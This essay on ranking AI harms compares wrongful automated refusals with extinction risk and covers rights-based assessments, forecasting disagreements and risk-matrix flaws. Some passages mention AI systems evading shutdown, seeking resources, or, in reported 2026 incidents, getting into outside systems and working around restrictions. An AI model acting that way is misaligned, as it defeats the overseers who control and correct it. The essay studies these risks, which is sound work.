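Many people will find A's rate hard to defend. One way to examine it is by counting years of life. If a death takes away 40 years, and a wrongful refusal makes one year a fifth worse, then 200 refusals equal one death and extinction outweighs the refusals by 16 to 1. For A's ranking to hold, the average refusal would have to take away more than 3.2 good years (40 divided by 12.5). A might argue that it does, because some people who lose a job offer also lose their home or their health. That claim is partly factual, so researchers could investigate this part of the disagreement by following rejected applicants.

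A may also insist that harms that are certain to happen take priority over possible ones, whatever the expected totals. A trade-off rate between refusals and deaths can't express this priority, which concerns how to treat uncertainty, so A would have to state it separately.

The difference between A's rate and B's affects the ranking only if the chance of extinction is between 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 800. Above that range, extinction outweighs the refusals even at A's rate, and below it, the refusals outweigh extinction even at B's. The groups disagree because their agreed estimate, 1 in 1,000, falls within the range. If new evidence raised that estimate to 1 in 100, both groups would put extinction first without changing their values.

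### The top of the scale

On the invented scale, a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills everybody have the same severity level, although the second kills 8,000 times as many. This cap can distort priorities. Suppose a government can remove either a 1% chance of a disaster with 2 million deaths or a 0.9% chance of extinction. Both disasters are at level 5 and the first is slightly more likely, so the extinction risk would never rank higher on the matrix. Yet removing the extinction risk prevents 72 million expected deaths, compared with 20,000 for the other option.

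A cap still has advantages. It limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating the severity of a favoured harm. Few people have a reliable sense of the difference between 100 million deaths and a billion, so extra levels may add little information. And if officials use the matrix only to pick out harms that need a closer look, both disasters will get one. A cap does much more damage when they use the same matrix to divide a budget.

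Removing the cap is fairly simple if the scale counts only people alive today. The groups could add levels at 10 million, 100 million and a billion deaths, and end the scale at the world's population. The case for this seems strong to me if the list includes extinction, because a scale that rates extinction the same as a bad pandemic leaves out most of what B is worried about.

Counting future generations is a bigger step. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. If each of these counts as much as a death, a chance of extinction above 1 in 10 million outweighs the 100 million refusals at A's trade-off rate, and a chance above 1 in a billion does so at B's. The choice of rate then hardly matters, because even a firm sceptic would struggle to show that the chance is below either threshold.

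Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. A tiny probability of something enormous overrides everything else. This affects B as well as A. Someone could claim a one-in-a-million chance that slowing down AI will leave humanity unable to stop some other disaster, and the same arithmetic would give that claim great weight. The ranking would then depend on comparing tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

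However, it seems arbitrary to ignore people because of when they are born. Poison that leaks from a waste store in 300 years will hurt people nearby as much as a leak today would. Unlike those people, the generations lost to extinction will never exist, and some philosophers hold that nobody can be harmed by not being born. On that view, extinction is as bad as 8 billion deaths, perhaps plus the loss of human culture. Others think a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people and lets humanity recover, and the obvious explanation is the loss of future generations.

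The groups could also give the future less weight because something else might end humanity first. With a 1% chance of that per century, the expected future shrinks from a million years to about 10,000, and the number of future lives falls to a trillion. At A's rate, extinction then outweighs the refusals if its probability is above 1 in 100,000. The adjustment is reasonable, but it only changes how likely extinction must be to outweigh the refusals. A and B would do better to calculate the ranking with and without future generations and publish both results, so readers can see how much the ranking depends on counting them.

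### The objection that rights are not for trading

Some people object to any trade-off rate for rights, however carefully chosen. Imagine a welfare office whose fraud-detection system saves enough money to pay for medical care that prevents 20 deaths a year. The system also wrongly accuses 2,000 claimants a year, most of them immigrants. If 1,000 false accusations are as bad as one death, the accusations count as two deaths, and the system prevents far more harm than it causes. Someone who regards rights as limits would say that the savings don't excuse accusing innocent people, even if the system reduces total harm. In the Netherlands, an automated system did wrongly flag thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud.

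The best argument for this position is that adding up harms and benefits lets a large group gain at the expense of a small one. Rights exist partly to protect the smaller group, but if a severity scale gives each violation a modest weight, the violation can be outweighed whenever enough other people benefit.

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, distinguish two traditions in law and social science. In a rights-based approach, conduct either respects a right or violates it, while a harm-based approach grades harms by likelihood and severity. Malgieri and Santos want to keep the focus on rights but measure interference by degrees, from ordinary social contact to outright violation. They propose several separate measures that cover effects on individuals, groups and society. They also complain that existing methods rely on words such as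 "gravity" and "intensity", which mostly restate the question of how severe an impact is.

An absolute ban on trading off rights is hard to apply consistently. European human rights law treats only a few rights, such as freedom from torture, as absolute. Courts let governments restrict most others when the restriction is necessary and proportionate, which involves weighing the right against other interests. Nearly every public system also risks wronging somebody, so a rule against any such risk would forbid almost all of them. A more practical rule needs someone to choose a threshold for acceptable risk.

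The objection is also stronger against some uses of a matrix than others. It gives the welfare office a good reason to stop what it is doing, but it gives much less guidance to a government that can prevent only one of two violations by other people. Extinction would violate everyone's right to life, so an appeal to rights does not automatically favour prioritising A's harms. B could also propose that no company may expose the whole population to a risk of death without people's consent.

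A and B could therefore check proposed actions against a short list of limits before using the severity scale, and reject any action that crosses a limit, however high its benefits. This would answer much of the objection, though the groups would still have to agree on the limits and on how probable a violation must be to rule out an action.

### How rights-based assessments rate severity

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) shows how an assessment can describe severity without starting from a single number. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, offers it as guidance for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The guidance divides severity into three parts. "Scale" is how serious the harm is. "Scope" is how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long it lasts. "Reversibility" is how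 far people can return to their earlier situation, and how much effort this takes. Assessors judge probability separately and consider each affected group in turn.

For the two harms in the example, an assessment in these terms might look like this:

| | Wrongful refusals | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Lost income, sometimes a lost home | Death |
| **Scope** | 100 million people | Everyone alive |
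| **Reversibility** | Partial: a later job does not restore lost years | None |
| **Probability** | Close to 100% | 0.1% |

In the first three rows, extinction is the more severe harm, which A never denied. The dispute begins when the groups combine severity with probability, and HUDERIA lets users choose how to do this. They may use a calculation, a risk matrix or a set of rules, and may give special attention to grave harms that affect few people and lighter harms that affect many. So the groups still need trade-off rates at this stage, but everyone can see how the raters judged each part beforehand.

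Reversibility is probably the most useful addition for A and B. Both worry about permanent harm, whether from extinction or from a group's entrenched disadvantage, and both can use reversibility to argue for acting early. HUDERIA also notes that some people may recover from the same harm more easily than others. For example, a refused loan may set a wealthy applicant back by a week but cause a poor one to lose their home.

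HUDERIA asks assessors to consider future people too, though in a narrower sense than longtermists do. Its questions concern effects that build up over a system's life and reach people later, and they don't require assessors to count people who would never be born.

It also combines limits with trade-offs. Early on, assessors ask whether a system is incompatible with human rights. If it is, they can reject it without going further. They also ask whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Someone who rejects every trade-off involving rights would accept the first question but distrust the second.

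The Council's Committee of Ministers approved the methodology in February 2025 and the first part of the supporting material in February 2026. Neither is legally binding, and states may adapt them or use something else. The combined edition, published in April 2026, did not yet include the detailed material on consulting affected people.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and private providers of public services that use high-risk AI systems, and from firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank whose AI system refuses loans would have to assess it, but a private company that uses AI to screen job applicants generally would not. The assessment must state which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific risks of harm they face, and what the organisation will do if the harm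 occurs, including how people can complain.

Article 27 contains no severity scale, although the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Article 27 also assesses the impact on rights only indirectly, because it covers risks of harm. An assessment could easily miss an unlawful decision that does its victim no measurable damage.

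The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, so organisations don't have to carry out this assessment until 2 December 2027. The amendment also requires the EU's AI Office to develop a template questionnaire. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, has called for clear and consistent guidance. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which the civil society group ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, already offers some guidance. AlgorithmWatch, which objects to ranking harms by expected numbers, contributed to the guide's questionnaire. The guide says an assessment should inform the decision to use a system instead of justifying it afterwards.

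Both procedures examine one AI system at a time. They can help a city decide whether to buy a particular AI system for welfare, but they were not designed to help a government divide money between preventing discrimination and preventing catastrophe.

### Who bears the harm

A total doesn't show how harm is distributed. The 100 million refusals could be one each for 100 million people or ten each for 10 million. The second is probably worse, because someone refused one job can apply elsewhere, while someone refused ten may be out of work for years. It is worse still if those 10 million people were already poor or belong to a group that employers have long excluded.

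The groups can include this in the calculation by giving extra weight to harms that fall on people who are already badly off. Suppose they double the weight for these people, and all the refusals fall on them. The refusals now count as 200 million, and the two harms tie at 25 refusals per death instead of 12.5. But extinction would kill badly-off people too. If they make up a quarter of the world's population, the same weighting raises the 8 million expected deaths to 10 million, and the tie falls to 20. Someone whose rate is 15 would now put the refusals first, but B's ranking would not change.

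Raters may also disagree about severity because the harm would affect them differently. Yu and colleagues argue that when demographic groups systematically rate the same scenario differently, the disagreement is useful information about whose values a test reflects. A and B should therefore record who gave each rating, especially if few raters have faced the harm.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) centres its method on the people affected. It also tries to avoid trade-off rates by using only the order of severity levels. Raters may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than inconvenience, without agreeing on how much worse. The team applied this approach to 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of cases involving AI and automation. Each annotation records a category of harm and the group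 it affected.

The severity order in their main analysis ranks nine affected groups rather than types of harm. The general public ranks highest, followed by government and then vulnerable groups, while artists and other content creators rank lowest. Each category of harm gets a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when a larger share of its incidents affects groups near the top. Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm scores lowest, at 0.51. Physical and psychological harm both score 0.73 because the score depends on whom they affect, not on what happened to those people. The number of incidents in a category doesn't affect its score either.

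Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and invite users to choose another. Across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so the choice can matter a great deal. But the ranking of the harms barely changed when the team randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times. This result is somewhat reassuring for A, which might want vulnerable groups at the top, because moving them there takes only two swaps. However, it provides little evidence about groups who would choose very different orders.

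The method also does not escape numbers entirely. Its score works out as the average rank of the affected groups, minus a half, divided by nine. Suppose one kind of harm always falls on the group in fifth place, and another falls equally often on the groups in first and ninth place. Both have an average rank of 5 and a score of 0.5. They are equally bad only if the steps between ranks are equal, which is the assumption the method was meant to avoid. (Multiplying level numbers in a risk matrix raises a similar difficulty.)

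Even a scale that only ranked harms by severity could not settle the dispute between A and B. They already agree that extinction is worse than 100 million refusals, but they disagree about whether it is so much worse that it should take priority at a probability of 0.1%. A ranking alone can answer that only when the worse harm is also at least as likely.

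## Estimating likelihood when the groups trust different evidence

In the worked example, A and B both gave human extinction a likelihood of 0.1%, but real estimates are often much further apart. The groups disagree mostly about the likelihood of catastrophe, since both accept that automated discrimination is already happening. Some of the gap reflects real differences in belief, but some depends on the period the question covers, the event it names, the safeguards it assumes, and the words people use to answer it.

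### The period and the event

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They gave probabilities for several outcomes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. These are the median answers:

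| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe by 2100** | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| **Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100** | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| **Extinction, loss of half the population, or very low well-being, before 2100** | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| **The same three outcomes within 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The 22 people disagree by a factor of 167 on one row of the table and hardly at all on another. The sceptics think AI may well do severe damage, but they doubt that it will kill nearly everyone, and doubt even more that it will do so this century. They put the chance that human misuse of AI will cause a large fall in well-being by 2100 at 4%, twice the concerned group's estimate.

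A matrix with a thousand-year horizon would therefore show near agreement between people who disagree widely about what will happen to their grandchildren. A very short horizon can also hide the disagreement. A 20% risk by 2100, spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, would be about 0.3% a year. On the bus company's one-year scale, where anything below 1 in 100 is unlikely, both groups would rate the risk as unlikely. A and B can avoid both problems by rating each catastrophe over two periods, such as ten years and the rest of the century, and by rating extinction separately from disasters that many people survive.

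### Whether the estimate assumes safeguards

Two people can also estimate different likelihoods because one is more confident that somebody will step in. Suppose A and B both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if governments leave AI companies alone and at 1% if governments regulate them well. If A thinks good regulation is 90% likely and B thinks it is 20% likely, A's overall estimate is 1.9% and B's is 8.2%.

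- A's estimate: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%
- B's estimate: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

They agree completely about the technology and disagree about politics, but a single likelihood column would make it look the other way round.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard book talk for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. They had adapted the question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which did not include that condition and had a median answer of 5%. The added condition probably explains only part of the difference, since people who attend a talk about extinction are not typical.

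Risk managers usually record a risk twice, once without safeguards and once with those already in place. For AI, the second figure needs a list of the safeguards it assumes, because raters could count either the laws in force today or the laws they expect by 2040. If governments add safeguards in response to an alarming estimate, the catastrophe becomes less likely, and the estimate will look too high in hindsight even if it was right at the time.

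### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Many matrices describe likelihood levels in words, which readers translate into very different numbers. The best-known experiments concern reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns each term a range. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "unlikely" means at most 33%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%.

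The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. The volunteers' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They often took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions did not fix this, but putting the numbers next to the words in each sentence brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. The team later found a similar pattern in samples from 24 countries.

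The official definitions also differ. "Unlikely" covers 5–20% in Kestin and Soares's survey, up to 33% in the IPCC's reports, and less than 1% on the bus company's scale. By the IPCC's definition, the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are both "unlikely", so the two groups could agree that catastrophe is unlikely while giving very different probabilities.

The obvious remedy is to state likelihoods as numbers, although AlgorithmWatch's complaint about false precision applies to them. Ezra Karger, a researcher on the 2023 study, made the case for numbers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who argue about AI policy already rely on forecasts but rarely state the belief they start from. A written probability lets others see that belief, even if it is wrong. Raters can reduce the false precision by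 giving a range and their reasons.

### Estimates without a past frequency

The bus company can count its crashes, but there is no comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. The field's roughly 70 years without one are very weak evidence that the risk is low. If each year were a comparable trial, a common statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) would rule out only annual risks above about 4%, and the estimates of both groups in the 2023 study fit within that limit. The years are not comparable anyway, because the systems of the 1980s could not have caused a catastrophe no matter what their builders did.

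The sceptics in the study started from how the world usually works. They argued that it tends to change slowly, that new technologies take longer to spread than their inventors expect, and that long chains of theoretical reasoning about the future are often wrong. They also thought it would be extremely hard to kill everybody, including people in remote places. The concerned group started from how the technology works and where it seems to be heading. They argued that progress has been fast, that nobody knows how to give an advanced system reliably safe goals, and that companies have incentives to cut corners. They also expected "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched off.

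Both groups used base rates. The concerned group pointed out that other species often die out when a more intelligent one appears, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived. The groups disagreed about which past cases resemble the arrival of powerful AI, a question that statistics can't settle.

The two groups also disagreed about whether extinction or survival depends on many conditions being met. Suppose extinction requires six things to go wrong, and each has a one in three chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%. Now suppose survival requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance if the others have. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These invented numbers give results close to the two groups' medians, even though each step is more likely to go well in the second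 calculation. The second result is higher because a single failure is enough to cause extinction, whereas in the first calculation society has six chances to prevent it. A and B would probably learn more by asking how many failures society could survive than by comparing their final percentages.

### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 study followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament as a meeting of two groups with different claims to knowledge about the future. The groups were specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events over short periods. The tournament rewarded both for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. The median AI specialist put the chance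 of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much.

Critics suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the arguments, or that the specialists were the wrong people to make them. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction through AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists with a good knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

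The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on why AI might transform the century, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's view and propose questions on which they might disagree. Between calls they argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

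| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Median sceptic** | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| **Median concerned participant** | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the public and political reaction to GPT-4 as their reason. Only one cited a better understanding of something the groups had debated, the rate at which species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five moved up and four moved down. (Another went up only to correct a typing error.)

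The disagreement does not seem to come mainly from misunderstanding, because when Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on each side, each group's account of the other's case largely matched what the other group had written. They concluded that the groups differ in their long-run expectations about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often such systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. The researchers saw broader differences in worldview behind these expectations, including how far to trust an argument with many steps. They left open how much personality, or loyalty to one's own circle, contributes.

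Still, 22 people chosen for their disagreement can't show how the wider public would respond. They also don't match Groups A and B well. The sceptics were mostly expert forecasters, and they weren't recruited for an interest in discrimination or workers' rights. Several considered themselves worried about AI, and one called a 1% risk of catastrophe high. A real Group A might share their estimates but want quite different policies. The design was also uneven, because the sceptics got the extra reading and the question sessions. That should have made it a favourable test of whether more exposure to the case for concern is enough to persuade people like them.

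Stubbornness of this kind is common when researchers work with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had tried it whether anyone had changed their beliefs, and about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when each theory holds, without giving up their own. People who disagree about the year 2100 cannot run an experiment together, as those scholars usually could.

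### The questions that would change minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, most of which time would settle by 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasts, of about ten minutes each, and four longer ones. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would then think of the risk of catastrophe. The researchers worked out what a "no" would imply. These are the median estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 for four of the questions:

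| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if yes / if no | Concerned group: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| **An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown** | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
| **Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates** | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32% |
| **Two major powers are at war for a year** | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 19% |
| **US economic growth averages 4% a year or more from 2023** | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% / 25% |

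(A group's medians can come from different people, so the two figures need not average out to its starting estimate.)

Of the questions studied, whether an evaluator would find dangerous abilities in AI was expected to bring the groups closest together. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but that sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from a no, which would slightly lower the concerned group's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair in which Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%. The gap between them would grow to about 30 percentage points if the evaluator found the dangerous abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. Weighted by how likely the two thought each answer, the gap would fall from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction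 of roughly 5%.

No question could have led the sceptics to expect a much larger change in their estimates, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is very confident must therefore expect to stay confident. For example, someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% cannot think there is more than a 10% chance that they will put it at 1% in 2030, because that possibility alone would bring the average above 0.1%.

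Each group would learn most from seeing people on its own side change their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would raise their estimate of extinction to 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was the one about the five safety researchers, including Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the Harvard study. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers would ignore the result, so it would probably widen the gap between the groups. A panel that let one group's experts decide whether a danger had appeared would have the same problem.

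Participants sometimes disagreed about what an event would mean, even within a group. Ten of the 22 thought that world economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Such growth might show that people can control very powerful AI, or that AI has become powerful enough to be dangerous.

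### What the incidents of 2026 should change

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed cases in which its models got into outside systems or worked around restrictions. These cases don't answer the question about an evaluator, because a yes requires a finding that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. They are still evidence, though, and one can calculate how much weight to give them.

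Suppose A puts catastrophe at 1% and B at 20%, and both think such incidents are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each should double their odds. A moves from 1% to about 2%, and B from 20% to about 33%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 31, even though they interpret the evidence in the same way. But A's estimate has doubled, which could matter a great deal if A's ranking was close to changing.

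To move someone from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one. That would take nearly eight independent findings, each as strong as the incidents in this example. A might also reject the factor of two because misbehaving software is normal in safe worlds too. That disagreement is at least more specific than their original one, and the groups could discuss it before the next incident.

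### Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubts

People on the concerned side often suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some support for this among 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while those in the other saw it as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Only 21% of all the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

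Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the survey can't establish this. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated (0.23, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and people may read about safety because they are already worried. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came through the same fellowship programme as Field. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are also a strong counterexample, since they could explain the case for concern and still rejected it.

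Field's survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Participants' opinions hardly changed, and there was no clear difference between the passages.

The Harvard event had a larger effect. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% gave the same answer both times.

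Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers also became more confident. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But a persuasive hour-long talk could produce the same result whether or not the speaker was right. The survey had no comparison group and was taken immediately after the talk, which one of its authors gave.

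If A and B recruit members of the public as raters for a shared assessment, whoever briefs them last may shift their likelihood estimates by a whole level of the scale. Both groups should therefore brief the raters, in an order that varies between sessions, and the raters should record an estimate before the first briefing.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They cover subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. This record therefore gives little reason to prefer one group's long-run forecasts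 over the other's.

The specialists' forecasts about AI were sometimes more accurate than the superforecasters'. The specialists expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, while the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Some later forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. They predicted 60% on simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that forecasters in one survey had also underestimated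 revenue, predicting about half of what the leading AI companies went on to earn. The project's own scenario of very rapid progress was slightly too low on OpenAI's revenue.

By October 2026, it was clearer that forecasts had tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but he underestimated it too.

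This counts against the expectation that technology develops slowly, which was part of the sceptics' reason for their low estimates. Nine of the 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters. Anyone who held that expectation in 2023 should now hold it less firmly.

It does not refute the rest of their case. Both groups already thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and a score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about whether such a system would want to kill people, could do so, or would meet effective resistance. Faster progress may also raise the risk by leaving less time for regulation, or lower it by producing alarming incidents early enough for governments to react.

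### Using short-term forecasts together

Shared short-term forecasts can narrow long-term disagreement, though probably by much less than people hope. In the adversarial collaboration, answering one of the best questions was expected to close about 5% of the gap. Answering several questions together might close more, but the researchers did not ask participants to consider combinations. Disagreements between worldviews may also persist despite a good deal of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the scenario of very rapid progress, and hard even to understand one worldview while committed to another.

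The forecasts are still worth making if A and B each write down in advance the event, the date, and who will judge whether it happened. Each group should also record how likely it would consider catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. Without those two estimates, a sceptic can dismiss an alarming incident as ordinary software trouble, and a worried researcher can treat a quiet year as luck. The forecasts should also include questions about social harms, such as whether automated screening will wrongly reject more than a million applicants in a year, so that they test A's expectations as well as B's.

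Both groups would have to accept the judge. An outside evaluator with published criteria is a better choice than five safety researchers or a panel of superforecasters. The criteria also need to be detailed, because a sceptic and a worried researcher could easily agree on a probability while imagining different events. Participants in the 2023 study complained that some of their answers depended almost entirely on what would count as resisting shutdown.

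## Placing harms in the matrix

Once A and B have estimated how likely and how severe a harm is, they can place it in the matrix in seconds. This step adds no information and loses a good deal, because every harm in a cell gets the same score. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows how serious this loss can be. Its results apply to any matrix whose colours should follow likelihood times severity, whether the risks are fuel leaks or AI disasters.

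### How a smaller risk can score higher

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 in five equal bands. Harm X is likely and fairly mild, while harm Y is less likely and worse.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm X** | 0.85 (level 5) | 0.21 (level 2) | 5 × 2 = 10 | 0.18 |
| **Harm Y** | 0.39 (level 2) | 0.59 (level 3) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 0.23 |

X gets the higher score because of rounding, although Y carries about 29% more risk. X only just reaches level 2 for severity, the same level a harm at 0.39 would get. Y narrowly misses the next level on both scales. If both of its estimates were 0.02 higher, it would score 3 × 4 = 12 and overtake X.

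This error favours the likelier harm, which is the kind A worries about. With other values, the error favours B. A harm with likelihood 0.41 and severity 0.81 scores 15, while one with likelihood 0.99 and severity 0.39 scores 10, even though the first harm carries less risk (0.33 against 0.39).

Real standards produce the same kind of error. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of Cox's that uses a US military matrix. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both probably happen often enough for the top frequency level, but an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds does not, so the weekly leak ranks higher. Yet the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. The example matters to A because wrongly rejecting a single application is also a small harm that can add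 up when it happens often.

### Cox's conditions for the colours

Cox set out three conditions that a matrix must meet to avoid at least the worst of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them. "Weak consistency" requires every harm in a red cell to carry more risk than every harm in a green one. "Betweenness" requires that a small rise in both likelihood and severity never takes a harm straight from green to red.

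The remaining condition, "consistent colouring", would ideally give the same colour to all harms with the same risk. No matrix can do this, because cells have straight edges and harms with the same risk lie on a curve. The curve for a risk of 0.2, for example, passes through likelihood 0.2 and severity 1, likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.5, and likelihood 1 and severity 0.2. Cox therefore applies the condition only to red and green cells and accepts inconsistencies in yellow ones.

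These requirements determine most of the colouring. For instance, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell covers likelihoods and severities from 0.4 to 0.6, and the neighbouring cell, with the same likelihoods but severities from 0.6 to 0.8, is red. A harm at 0.59 on both scales would be green with a risk of 0.35, while a harm with likelihood 0.41 and severity 0.61 would be red with a risk of only 0.25.

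Cells in the lowest row or column can't be red either. The lowest band goes down to zero, so each of these cells includes harms with almost no risk. Under Cox's full theorem, all cells in the lowest row and column must be green, and none in the next row or column may be red. On a matrix with three colours and three levels per scale, this leaves only one possible colouring.

| Likelihood | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
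|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low** | Green | Green | Green |

The bus company's matrix breaks these rules because it shows both late buses and fatal crashes in yellow. Counting "catastrophic" as 10 would turn the crash red, but that would be worse. "Unlikely" covers any chance below 1 in 100, so the chance of a crash could be 1 in 150 or 1 in a billion, and a one-in-a-billion crash should not be red.

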